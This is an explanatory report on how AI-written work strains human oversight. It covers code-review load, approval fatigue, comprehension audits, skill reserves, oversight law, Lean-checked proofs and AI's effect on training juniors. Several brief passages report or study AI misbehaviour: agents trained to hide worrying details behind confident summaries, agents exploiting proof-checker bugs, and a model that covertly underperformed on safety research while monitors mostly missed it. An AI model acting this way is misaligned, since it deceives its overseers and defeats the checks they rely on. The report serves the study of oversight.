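Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, described in Montoro's (2026) *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*. Scientific American puts the share before early 2025 in the low single digits. Over the three months to September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. The filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code goes into use without human changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a smaller increase, to eight times the quarterly average for 2021 to 2025, so the size of the rise depends on the period and perhaps on what the company counts.

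*Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development on models in August, up from none in February, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that a person can supervise and approve a result without understanding it, and add that OpenAI and Google also report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code.

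Suppose an engineer wrote 100 lines of code a day in 2024, and a colleague who could check 300 lines an hour reviewed them in 20 minutes. At 45 times the output, the review would take 15 hours a day, and the colleague couldn't share the work because every other engineer would be producing just as much. The volume of code would put pressure on oversight even if she had lost no skill, which is a different problem from the loss of knowledge that the engineers described in 2025.

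Reviewers who have too much to read need different remedies from reviewers who know too little. A skilled reviewer with too much to read can check a sample, concentrate on the riskiest parts or ask people to produce less. None of this helps a reviewer who can't recognise an error. The 2025 interviews are evidence that reviewers know less, though only from people's own accounts. The figures on Claude's output are evidence only of how much there is to review.

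Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of strain in public code review. They analysed 2,135 open-source repositories belonging to organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code by the end. Outside a few very high-volume accounts, people still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. But by June 2026, the number of comments they wrote per thousand lines in the changes they reviewed had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detectable AI and to 36% for those with it.

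A rough calculation suggests that comments per line fell because reviewers had more code to review. If output per person nearly tripled while comments per line fell by more than half, reviewers were writing about as many comments as before but spreading them over more code. Reviewers who had lost the ability to find problems would probably have written fewer comments in total. However, the two figures cover different groups of people, and comments per line may also have fallen because the code had fewer faults or because automated reviewers had already pointed them out.

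### How agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a person who gives a task to one of today's AI agents also has to approve its steps, judge whether they are safe and keep track of a plan that may change while it runs. The agent produces plans and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. People who approve one routine request after another stop paying attention to what they are approving, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". The paper argues that they also get less of the practice that taught them to judge such plans.

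Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that tired overseers could make later agents harder to oversee. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may use it in training. If overseers approve any plan with a confident, readable summary, training may reward agents for writing such summaries and leaving out details that would make people stop and think. They support this with research showing that people prefer and trust AI models that agree with them, but they present the full cycle only as a possibility.

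One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people a page to judge, while an agent takes actions that they are expected to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to it. Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs would solve the problem. The reply is that using these takes the same attention and knowledge that working with AI erodes, and that explanations can mislead. The experiment in which false explanations steered medical students to wrong answers supports this reply.

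The paper's evidence comes largely from chatbots, older kinds of automation and people's own accounts. It strongly supports the claim that agents are hard to oversee. The case that overseeing them makes people worse at oversight is weaker, because the paper cites no study that tested the same overseers before and after months of the work.

Some of the proposed remedies are for managers, who could stop rewarding reviewers for the amount they approve and make sure that nobody reviews work whose approval would benefit them. Managers could also check whether reviewers are spending less time on each item while approving as much as ever, which could mean that the reviewers are fatigued or that the AI has improved. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game it.

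### How much skill to keep in reserve

Many organisations don't rely on people alone to catch errors. Anthropic runs an automated Claude reviewer on every proposed code change, according to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*. Gan and Gan model what happens when an organisation loses a checker like this because it goes offline or the work moves into areas it can't judge. People must then catch the errors themselves.

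The model needs a measure of how well they do so, and it has to count false alarms as well as errors caught. Gan and Gan use a standard one:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of sound work flagged)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.282 and 5% becomes −1.645. Reviewers who catch 90% of errors while flagging 5% of sound work have a d′ of 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. Squaring d′ is useful because the squares for independent sources of evidence add up. In slightly simplified notation:

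d′² = B + K + G

The ability to detect errors, measured as d′², is the sum of B, K and G. B is what people can detect without special training, K is what skill at this particular task adds, and G is what the automated checker adds. K is the organisation's verification capacity. In the paper's illustration, B is 0.25, and G falls to zero when the checker fails. Catching 90% of errors without the checker takes a d′² of about 8.56, so K must be at least 8.31.

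Skill fades and has to be replaced:

K next month = q × K this month + gains from practice and training

Here q is the share of skill that survives each month. If training started after the failure takes L months to have any effect, the organisation's starting K must be at least the required K divided by q^(L − 1), so that enough skill remains until then.

Suppose a software company wants its reviewers to catch 90% of errors without the checker. Suppose also that the reviewers lose 10% of K each month, and that new training begins to help four months after the checker fails. The company needs a starting K of 8.31 / 0.9³, or 11.40. The table compares this company with one whose reviewers only just meet the 90% standard when the checker fails.

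| Months since the checker failed | K without a reserve | Errors caught | K with a reserve | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.31 | 90% | 11.40 | 96% |
| 1 | 7.48 | 87% | 10.26 | 94% |
| 2 | 6.73 | 84% | 9.23 | 92% |
| 3 | 6.06 | 81% | 8.31 | 90% |

The 10% monthly loss is invented, and nobody has measured the real rate for people who check AI's work. The example also assumes that reviewers don't improve while they check everything by hand. Gan and Gan note that if reviewers do improve, the company needs a smaller reserve. In many jobs reviewers probably would improve, especially if they soon found out which errors they had missed.

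A good checker can also leave a company with a weaker reserve. Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differ only in how good their checkers are. Each pays the full cost of its errors, foresees the loss of skill, and keeps up practice and training only as far as they are worth the cost.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with checker | When it fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
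|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the best checker stops routine practice entirely, because human skill adds little while the checker works. When the checker fails, the organisation's people catch only about a fifth of the errors. They regain most of their lost skill within ten periods, but the damage may happen in the first period.

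Giving up practice can be reasonable. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest. It does worse only when the checker fails, missing 41.3% of errors compared with 23.0%. Keeping more skill makes sense if errors during a failure are especially harmful, or if other people bear the harm. In the simulation, requiring reviewers to catch at least half of all errors whenever the checker fails raises costs by about 15% for the organisation with the best checker and does not raise them for the other two. An organisation that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors has less reason to keep people in practice. With the middle checker, its reviewers catch 23% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 50%.

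The model doesn't limit how much work reviewers can get through, so all of this concerns only reviewers who know less. The model also assumes that the organisation knows the checker has failed. If Claude both writes and reviews a company's code, an outage may stop both, and the company can wait. It is more dangerous if Claude keeps running but misses one kind of error in review, because nobody would think to check by hand. Gan and Gan suggest regularly retesting the checker on new cases with known answers, but this would reveal only the kinds of error that someone had thought to include.

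A gradual decline in people's skill is also hard to detect. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 errors and 100 sound cases measures d′² with a standard error of about 0.8. That is precise enough to show that a team is far below a 90% standard, but not to detect the loss of 0.37 that the organisation with the middle checker would suffer in one period without practice or training.

### Asking people to explain their own work

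Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly through comprehension audits. Independent auditors at an AI company would choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and spend about 90 minutes questioning the team responsible. The team could use software to find and display its work, but not to produce answers. For each important part of the design and the code, at least one team member would have to explain how it works and why the team built it that way. The team would also need to know its main results and how it got them. Nobody would have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does, because researchers in general can't yet do that.

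The auditors would grade what people understood when they approved the work, so they would give little notice to prevent cramming. If a team failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the team's work until the team had fixed the problem. After repeated failures, a whole unit would lose its permission to release.

In an invented example from the paper, a team has built a program that runs many training experiments, ranks the results and passes the best one on to other teams. An auditor asks what happens to an experiment that stops early, and the team leader says the program leaves it out of the ranking. A colleague opens the code and finds that the program fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed experiments, so an unfinished experiment could rank first. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, although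 somebody had reviewed every change to the code.

In another invented example, a team passes even though its analysis is flawed, because the engineer can explain what she did and recognises the flaw when the auditor asks about it. So a pass shows that people know their own work, but not that the work is right or that they would spot an error in somebody else's. A team that fails may have read the code without being able to follow it, or may never have had time to read it. Auditors would have to find out which, because training would help only the team that couldn't follow the code.

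The number of audits needed depends on how common failures are. If a share f of all the work would fail, the chance of finding at least one failure in n randomly chosen audits is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 10%, 22 audits give a 90% chance. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of this size would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours between them, and about 150 hours of company staff time, not counting the effort of giving auditors access and training them.

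These figures leave out the time people would need to understand work they now approve unread, which may be the largest burden. For engineers who produce 45 times as much code as in 2024, it could be far more than 150 hours. That would slow development. People who want slower development may accept this, but it gives competing companies a strong reason to weaken the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but neither has agreed to tests of what its staff understand.

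No company had tried the audits when the proposal appeared. Bodkin and colleagues concede that if a trial found few problems, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the audit had missed gaps in their understanding. Planting known errors would help distinguish these two explanations and would test the skill of checking more directly.

### What the law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires competent oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and lending. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers should be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to automation bias, and override or reverse what the system does. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight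 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Most of these duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, so organisations need to check which date applies to their kind of system.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could work without it. A hospital could put a well-qualified radiologist in charge of an AI system and keep her there for five years while she reads fewer and fewer scans unaided. A court might decide that "necessary competence" means current competence, but the Act gives the court no test to apply.

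US rules for nuclear reactors are much more specific. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Those who don't must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Every operator also takes a practical test each year. In aviation, Gan and Gan describe how the US regulator encouraged practice without measuring it. It urged airlines in 2013 to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government inspector found that the regulator lacked a good way to determine how often pilots did so.

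Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, raised a more basic objection in 2022. He argued that rules requiring human oversight assume abilities that people mostly lack, and can make a faulty system look safe because a person is nominally in charge of it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) cite him for the point that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. The breast-screening readers who missed more cancers when AI failed to mark them illustrate his concern, because they were trained for exactly this work.

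Green's objection is strongest against rules that only require a person to be present. The AI Act requires more than that, but some of its provisions may still be unrealistic. It calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but a research review cited by Gan and Gan found that neither training nor instructions had prevented this bias.

Green proposed requiring government agencies to show evidence that the planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. The evidence they need depends on the overseer's role. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the AI fails, catching its errors, and working with it so well that the two together do better than either alone. A radiologist who is out of practice may still catch an absurd diagnosis but be unable to take over a full day's scans. A hospital that planned to rely on her when the AI fails would therefore have to test how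 well she reads scans without it.

Even a strict version of these rules would not cover most of the people in Anthropic's study. A coding agent in a software company is not usually a high-risk system under the AI Act, so Articles 14 and 26 do not require the company to ensure that the engineers who approve the agent's code keep practising their own skills.

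## Could AI do the checking instead?

Comprehension audits, reserves of practised reviewers and rules on competent oversight all cost money and rest on the assumption that people must do the checking. If AI can find errors better than people can, organisations may not need the skill their staff are losing. An engineer who can no longer debug by hand would be no worse off than an accountant who can no longer add a column of figures by hand, and keeping her in practice would waste her time. This is the most serious objection to worrying about deskilling, and the best evidence for it comes from mathematics.

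### Proofs too long for anyone to read

In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof is code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic. If the kernel works properly and the proof adds no assumptions of its own, the theorem stated in the code follows from Lean's axioms.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. It concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a matrix. If the rows are (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas differ only in their signs, but the determinant of a large matrix can be computed quickly, and the new proofs show that no quick method exists for the permanent. Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) from the Chinese technology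 outlet 新智元, and no mathematician had checked the proof by hand when it appeared. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Lean nevertheless certifies both proofs well beyond the standard journals normally demand.

Three days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the code, which has 17 million lines. Reading one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days, but Lean's users confirmed the proof within a day. Torres also describes a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis written by a person. Readers using AI models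 reported problems in it within hours of its posting.

No amount of practice would let mathematicians finish checking each step of a proof like Alpöge's, so for such proofs it hardly matters whether they are losing that skill.

### When the experts were wrong

Most technical work doesn't come with a formal proof, but AI can still check an answer by working it out again. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. They gave each problem to five AI agents that could search the web and run code, then compared the agents' final answers with the physicists'. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 per problem on average. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 right, and the weakest agent got 21.

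Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists, they learned that the specialists' own solutions contained subtle errors. In each case, Astra's answer matched the corrected solution. Human answer keys have been wrong before. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in 6.5% of the official answers to MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions for AI.

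The physics result is good evidence that AI can expose mistakes that experts miss in their own work. It is weaker evidence that experts are unnecessary, because the specialists had to recheck their calculations to establish who was right. If a specialist and Astra had made the same mistake, the test would have counted it as a correct answer. The test also compared only final answers, and *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, warns that matching numbers don't show that the argument behind them is valid.

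Anthropic's use of automated review on its own code shows that the company finds an AI reviewer useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. To justify dropping human review, a company would have to plant bugs in AI-written code and compare what the AI reviewer catches alone with what it and a skilled engineer catch together.

### Proving the wrong claim

The kernel tests whether a proof establishes the theorem in the code, but not whether that theorem is the one people wanted. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks behind their confidence in Alpöge's proof. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people then compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. Machines did nearly all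 the work in the last three checks, but the first depended on people who understood the mathematics.

Suppose a company asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of payments from smallest to largest, along with a proof that the program works. A manager writes the claim to be proved as "no amount in the output is smaller than the one before it". The AI supplies a program that returns an empty list whatever the input, and proves the claim by pointing out that an empty list has no amounts that could be smaller than the one before. The proof is correct even though the program discards every payment, because the manager's claim doesn't require the output to contain the original payments.

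The manager adds that the output must contain every amount in the input and no others. If the input is 30, 10, 30, a program can still return 10, 30, which is in order and meets the new requirement. The proof is correct again, but somebody owed 30 doesn't get paid. The manager should have said that each amount must appear as many times in the output as in the input. An AI is unlikely to produce the first program by accident, but dropping duplicates is an ordinary programming mistake.

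Errors in a statement are most dangerous when they make it too weak, because a weak statement may be easy to prove and will then look sound once the kernel accepts the proof. A statement that claims too much is usually false, so the search for a proof will fail. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives an example from Alpöge's release, which also covers a more general form of the Riemann hypothesis. The formal statement has "less than" in two places, and changing this to "less than or equal to" would bring in known exceptions and make the claim false.

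Even so, Lean greatly reduces what people have to check. The statements in Alpöge's release take up about twenty lines, compared with 17 million for the whole library. A payroll clerk who can't program could spot the missing payment if someone stated the claim in plain words.

Other statements also need technical knowledge. Suppose the biology student's agent attaches a proof that its test raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the fertiliser does nothing. The proof is correct for sixty independent measurements. But if her sixty leaves provide only as much information as about eleven independent ones, the false-alarm rate is about 40%. She would have to recognise that her measurements aren't independent, so the proof doesn't apply to her experiment.

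### Checkers with the same fault

Having one AI check another helps less if both make the same mistake. One problem in *TheoPhysEval* required the areas of certain surfaces in a curved space. When Chandra and colleagues cut off web access, three agents, each built on a different developer's model, all calculated the lengths of curves instead. If one had checked another by redoing the problem, it could easily have confirmed the error. But Astra and Opus both solved the problem with web access, so a stronger checker could have caught the mistake. The risk is greatest when the best available model does the work, because no stronger model is available to check it.

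Proof checkers can be faulty too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a spike that year in the discovery of bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers, as AI models became good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI agent asked for a proof might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid one. Breitner, who works on Lean, hasn't seen an agent do this unless told to. Lean's users protect themselves by running the same proof through several independently written checkers, hoping that no two have the same bug. Breitner's own checker comes with a formal proof that it works correctly.

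An AI reviewer is harder to trust than a proof checker because it doesn't follow a fixed set of rules that people can inspect. It may also work below its ability. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this.

### What experts did with an AI's algorithm

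Even when a machine has confirmed that a result is right, experts may still have work to do on it. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) describe their work on an algorithm that Claude discovered. One problem it solves is 3SUM, which is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and many computer scientists had assumed that nobody could improve the exponent. An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, but Claude instead developed the faster algorithm, in a session with no human input.

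Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers, who simplified and strengthened it and replaced one part of the argument with known results. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure, which stores the input so that a computer can quickly answer later questions about it, and used this to refute parts of three further conjectures. Claude checked the paper's main results in Lean only after the researchers had finished writing.

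The method that Alman and Vassilevska Williams published for 3SUM takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers this is only about 1% less than n², and the estimate omits enormous overhead, so they call the method potentially impractical. They value it because it overturns an assumption on which researchers had built a large body of theory. They left out slightly faster algorithms, generated with Claude, because those were much more complicated. They preferred a method that people could understand, and a proof checker has no rule for making that choice.

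This is evidence that the experts contributed something, but it doesn't show that only experts could have done so. The two researchers used Claude throughout, including to check mathematical details, so we can't tell from the paper how much they would have achieved without it. Another AI session might also have simplified the algorithm if someone had asked it to.

AI-written proofs clearly need such work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on for many years. Her husband, Aaronson, quotes her first reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without AI help, and she had Astra piece together one of its main claims from statements scattered through the text. She could tell something was missing because she knew what such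 a proof ought to contain.

### Three cases for keeping human skill

Some people expect human checking to become unnecessary once AI can check work better without help. The trend favours this view. Margondai and colleagues list areas in which people still do better than AI, such as long tasks and novel problems, but acknowledge that this lead has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. Its supporters would have to show that AI checkers working alone catch at least as many serious errors as AI checkers working with experts, including in tasks that somebody specified wrongly and in work by the same model that does the checking. They would also have to show that AI will reach this point before the present experts lose their skills or retire, because an organisation that stops training people too early may have neither good human checkers nor good AI ones.

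Others want to keep human skill as a reserve for when the machines fail. They would have to show that people could take over and would be a better reserve than a second machine. A radiologist who stays in practice can read scans when the software is down, but nobody could take over the checking of a 17-million-line proof. For backup, Lean's users rely mainly on other proof checkers, which need little computing power and don't get worse without practice. This works because a fault in one checker is unlikely to appear in all the others. That is harder to ensure with AI models trained on much of the same material.

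A third view is that people need technical skill to decide what they want from AI. Osano argues that turning a vague situation into a mathematical problem requires understanding both the world and the mathematics. Chandra and colleagues think physicists must still choose the problems, because the agents they have used dwell on details that people find uninteresting and are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. They add that they can't quantify this and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

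This is the most convincing of the three cases, because better proof checking doesn't address it. But its defenders would have to show that people without the skill ask for the wrong thing even when a good AI helps them to ask. The payroll clerk example suggests that knowing their own business is sometimes enough. And an agent that always asked how many plants the student had fertilised might help someone who knew no statistics produce a sound analysis. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent and the same raw measurements to people with and without statistical training, and comparing how many in each group reach a valid conclusion.

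## Who becomes an expert if AI does the beginners' work?

If organisations want people who can check AI's work or decide what to ask of it, somebody has to train them. In many professions, people learn by doing simple work for someone more senior. Junior lawyers review contracts and junior analysts clean data, which both earns their pay and teaches them the profession. Harker (2026), in *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, argues that this work subsidised their training and that AI has cut the subsidy.

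The subsidy matters because employers are reluctant to pay for training in skills that are useful anywhere, a problem the economist Gary Becker identified. A rival can hire the person once she is trained. Simple work gets around this because juniors bring in money that covers their training. According to Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review, so it recovers the cost of training her before she can leave. Clients have little reason to pay such rates if AI can do the review.

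### A saving now and a loss later

Suppose a software company needs a year of routine work done. A junior would cost $80,000 ($60,000 in salary and $20,000 in supervisors' time), and AI would cost $20,000. If the company hires the junior, she becomes an expert in the second period, when she produces $250,000 worth of work and earns $200,000. Half of all trained juniors leave for a rival. If the company turns her away, she earns $60,000 elsewhere in the first period and $100,000 in the second, and produces as much as she earns. The table shows, with these invented figures, what each party gains or loses if the company trains her instead of using AI.

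| | Now | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | −$60,000 | +$25,000 | −$35,000 |
| Other employers | $0 | +$25,000 | +$25,000 |
| The junior | $0 | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| Everyone together | −$60,000 | +$150,000 | +$90,000 |

Training her would be worth $90,000 overall, but the company would lose $35,000, so it uses AI instead. Economists call the benefit to other employers an externality.

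The junior could rescue the deal by taking a pay cut of a little over $35,000, since she stands to gain $100,000. But she would have to live on less than $25,000, and a bank may not lend her the difference because it can't repossess a skill.

A fall in the number of experts isn't always a loss. If AI improves until becoming an expert would add only $50,000 to what the junior produces, training her costs more than the total benefit to everyone.

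### When training survives

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model a junior who does menial work for a senior in exchange for training, because she has no savings and can't simply promise to pay later. AI takes over the simplest work, so she is of no use until she knows enough to outperform it. But AI may also make fully trained people more productive. In the model, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI if a fully trained person produces more than e (about 2.718) times as much as a novice who can only just outperform AI.

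A simplified version shows where e comes from. Suppose the junior works unpaid and can leave at any time, so the senior teaches her just fast enough to make staying worthwhile. What she could earn elsewhere must then grow at the interest rate, r. If she starts at an output of x a year and finishes at X, her work during training is worth this much to the senior in today's money:

x × ln(X/x) / r

The senior gains most from a junior who starts with a middling level of skill, because a less skilled junior produces little and a more skilled one soon finishes and leaves. The best starting point is always X/e, which is about 37 if X is 100. If r is left out, the senior gains 37 by starting the junior there, compared with 23 by starting her at 10 and 18 by starting her at 80.

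AI that can do work up to a level of 30 therefore doesn't reduce the senior's gain, because he would have taught the junior that much straight away. AI at a level of 80 halves his gain, which may then no longer cover the cost of taking her on. But if AI also raises the expert's output from 100 to 250, the ratio is back above e. When the ratio is below e, training is no longer guaranteed, but it may still happen.

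Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) describes possible remedies, including public grants or loans, and contracts that commit trained juniors to a period of lower pay. In the software example, any subsidy above $35,000 would make training worthwhile for the company. Rayo prefers better education, so that graduates start out worth more to an employer than AI alone.

### Who juniors learn from

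Juniors may learn less even if employers hire as many of them as before. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which each junior acquires exactly the skill of the expert she works for, and only the best experts can afford to hire. If each of these experts needs five juniors, the top fifth of experts train the whole next generation. If AI does some of the work and each expert needs only four, the top quarter train it. Every junior still has a job, but some now learn from less skilled experts and later pass on less skill.

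Output rises as soon as AI arrives, but skill then grows more slowly. Suppose skill follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 3, in which a few people are far better than the rest. On Ide's assumptions, skill is then multiplied each generation by the cube root of the number of juniors per expert. Going from five juniors per expert to four cuts growth from 71% to 59% per generation. Juniors would accept lower pay to work for the best experts, but their pay can't fall below zero.

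The result reverses if AI saves experts enough time. If each project needs four juniors instead of five, but an expert can run 50% more projects, the expert trains six juniors for every five before. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on where displaced juniors go. The assumption that juniors copy their mentor's skill exactly is too strong, though Ide cites a study of a large company in which young engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code.

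### New tasks for beginners

AI may also create work for juniors to learn from. In Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, workers learn at a rate proportional to

tasks that exist − tasks that AI does

Managers use AI to automate old tasks and to create new ones. If an industry has 100 tasks and AI does 40, people learn from 60. If AI then takes over another 20 but helps managers create 30, people learn from 70. No single firm considers how its choices affect learning across the industry, so firms automate too much and create too few new tasks. A general tax on AI could backfire by also discouraging the creation of new tasks, so the paper proposes taxing the profits from automation and subsidising new tasks.

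In the April 2026 version, the same economy could settle into either high or low learning, and cheaper AI would help in the first case and harm in the second. Afrouzi and colleagues revised this result in slides from that summer. There, the effect of new tasks dominates while AI is fairly unproductive, and the effect of automation dominates once AI is very productive. Learning then collapses, but even a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would allow it, because training people would no longer be worth the cost. Markets lead to a worse outcome than the planner would choose only when AI's productivity is between these two levels.

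Experts can also become scarcer without any externality. In *Immiserizing Automation*, Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia (2026) assume that juniors can borrow freely. In their model, automating junior tasks lowers junior pay and raises senior pay, and since people prefer money sooner, fewer of them choose careers that take years of experience. Automation then lowers long-run output if AI is barely cheaper than juniors, though larger savings can outweigh the loss. Preventing the loss would hurt somebody, such as today's seniors, who receive the higher senior pay but were juniors before junior pay fell. Asriyan and colleagues tested the idea on American industries that use robots, and found that employment fell more and the workforce grew older where robots had mostly taken junior tasks.

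All four models assume that people become experts by doing junior work, so their results would be less worrying if people could learn as well in some other way.

### Hiring since 2022

The best-known evidence on beginners' jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses the payroll company ADP's records of 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. More experienced workers showed no such gap. Employers had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more.

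Rising interest rates, remote work or a poor market for graduates might also have reduced employment in the same occupations. The table compares the change in young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the change in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each explanation.

| Adjusted for | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
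| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and the rest could be chance. But adjusting for education may remove some of AI's own effect, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge that degrees teach.

Technology companies' overhiring during the pandemic and their later cuts don't fully explain the gap, which remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms and computer occupations. The exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the others by November 2022, so the later fall wasn't just a correction. However, some divergence began before ChatGPT, the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records, and the researchers do not claim that AI caused it.

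The timing is also a reason for caution about attributing the shortfall to AI. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that until December 2025 AI wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. The shortfall had already reached 15% by July 2025, so if he is right, most of it has another cause, unless employers stopped hiring because they expected AI to improve.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes an engineering graduate who sent about 450 applications, starting with entry-level data-analysis jobs, and got no offers. Yet *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it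 included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, but that broader rate hadn't risen significantly either.

Both studies could be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but manages a shop has a job but isn't learning to program. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, which would partly hide an effect that built up gradually from 2023.

### Fewer juniors, or juniors who learn less

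Payroll records show how many juniors employers hire, but not how much those juniors learn. Suppose an industry normally hires 100 juniors and 60 of them become experts. If it hires 19% fewer and trains them equally well, it gets about 49 experts. If it still hires 100 but only 49% become experts, the loss is the same but doesn't appear in payroll records. If both happen, it gets about 40.

The two problems need different remedies. A hiring subsidy would help with the first but do little for juniors who spend their days pasting in an AI's code. The trial with the Trio library suggests that such juniors learn less, but it lasted only an afternoon. Afrouzi and colleagues cite a Boston Consulting Group report in which 53% of business leaders were concerned that junior staff were developing more slowly, but this figure doesn't measure how quickly those staff actually developed.

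Records of how people use AI don't show whether they are learning to do the work themselves. The Anthropic Economic Index, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues used to identify occupations where AI mainly replaces human work, draws on more than four million conversations. It can show that an analyst asked for a statistical test and received one, but not whether she could have chosen the test herself or will be able to next year. Fan calls this the "stock–formation gap", because the records show people using their existing stock of skills but not whether they are forming new ones.

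The records also come mostly from skilled work. When Fan matched the index to 670 American occupations, exposure to AI averaged 12% to 13% in those that require at least a bachelor's degree and less than 1% in those that require little preparation. If experts use AI well while beginners learn nothing from it, reports based on such data could show excellent results for years.

Researchers would have to link each person's AI conversations, with consent, to tests of what that person can do without AI to find out whether skills are forming. Fan proposes testing people before they use AI, soon afterwards, after a delay, and on unfamiliar problems. Researchers would also need to code the conversations for whether the person or the AI did the planning, writing, checking and correcting. To establish cause, they would randomly vary whether the AI gives answers, hints or feedback on the person's own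 attempt.

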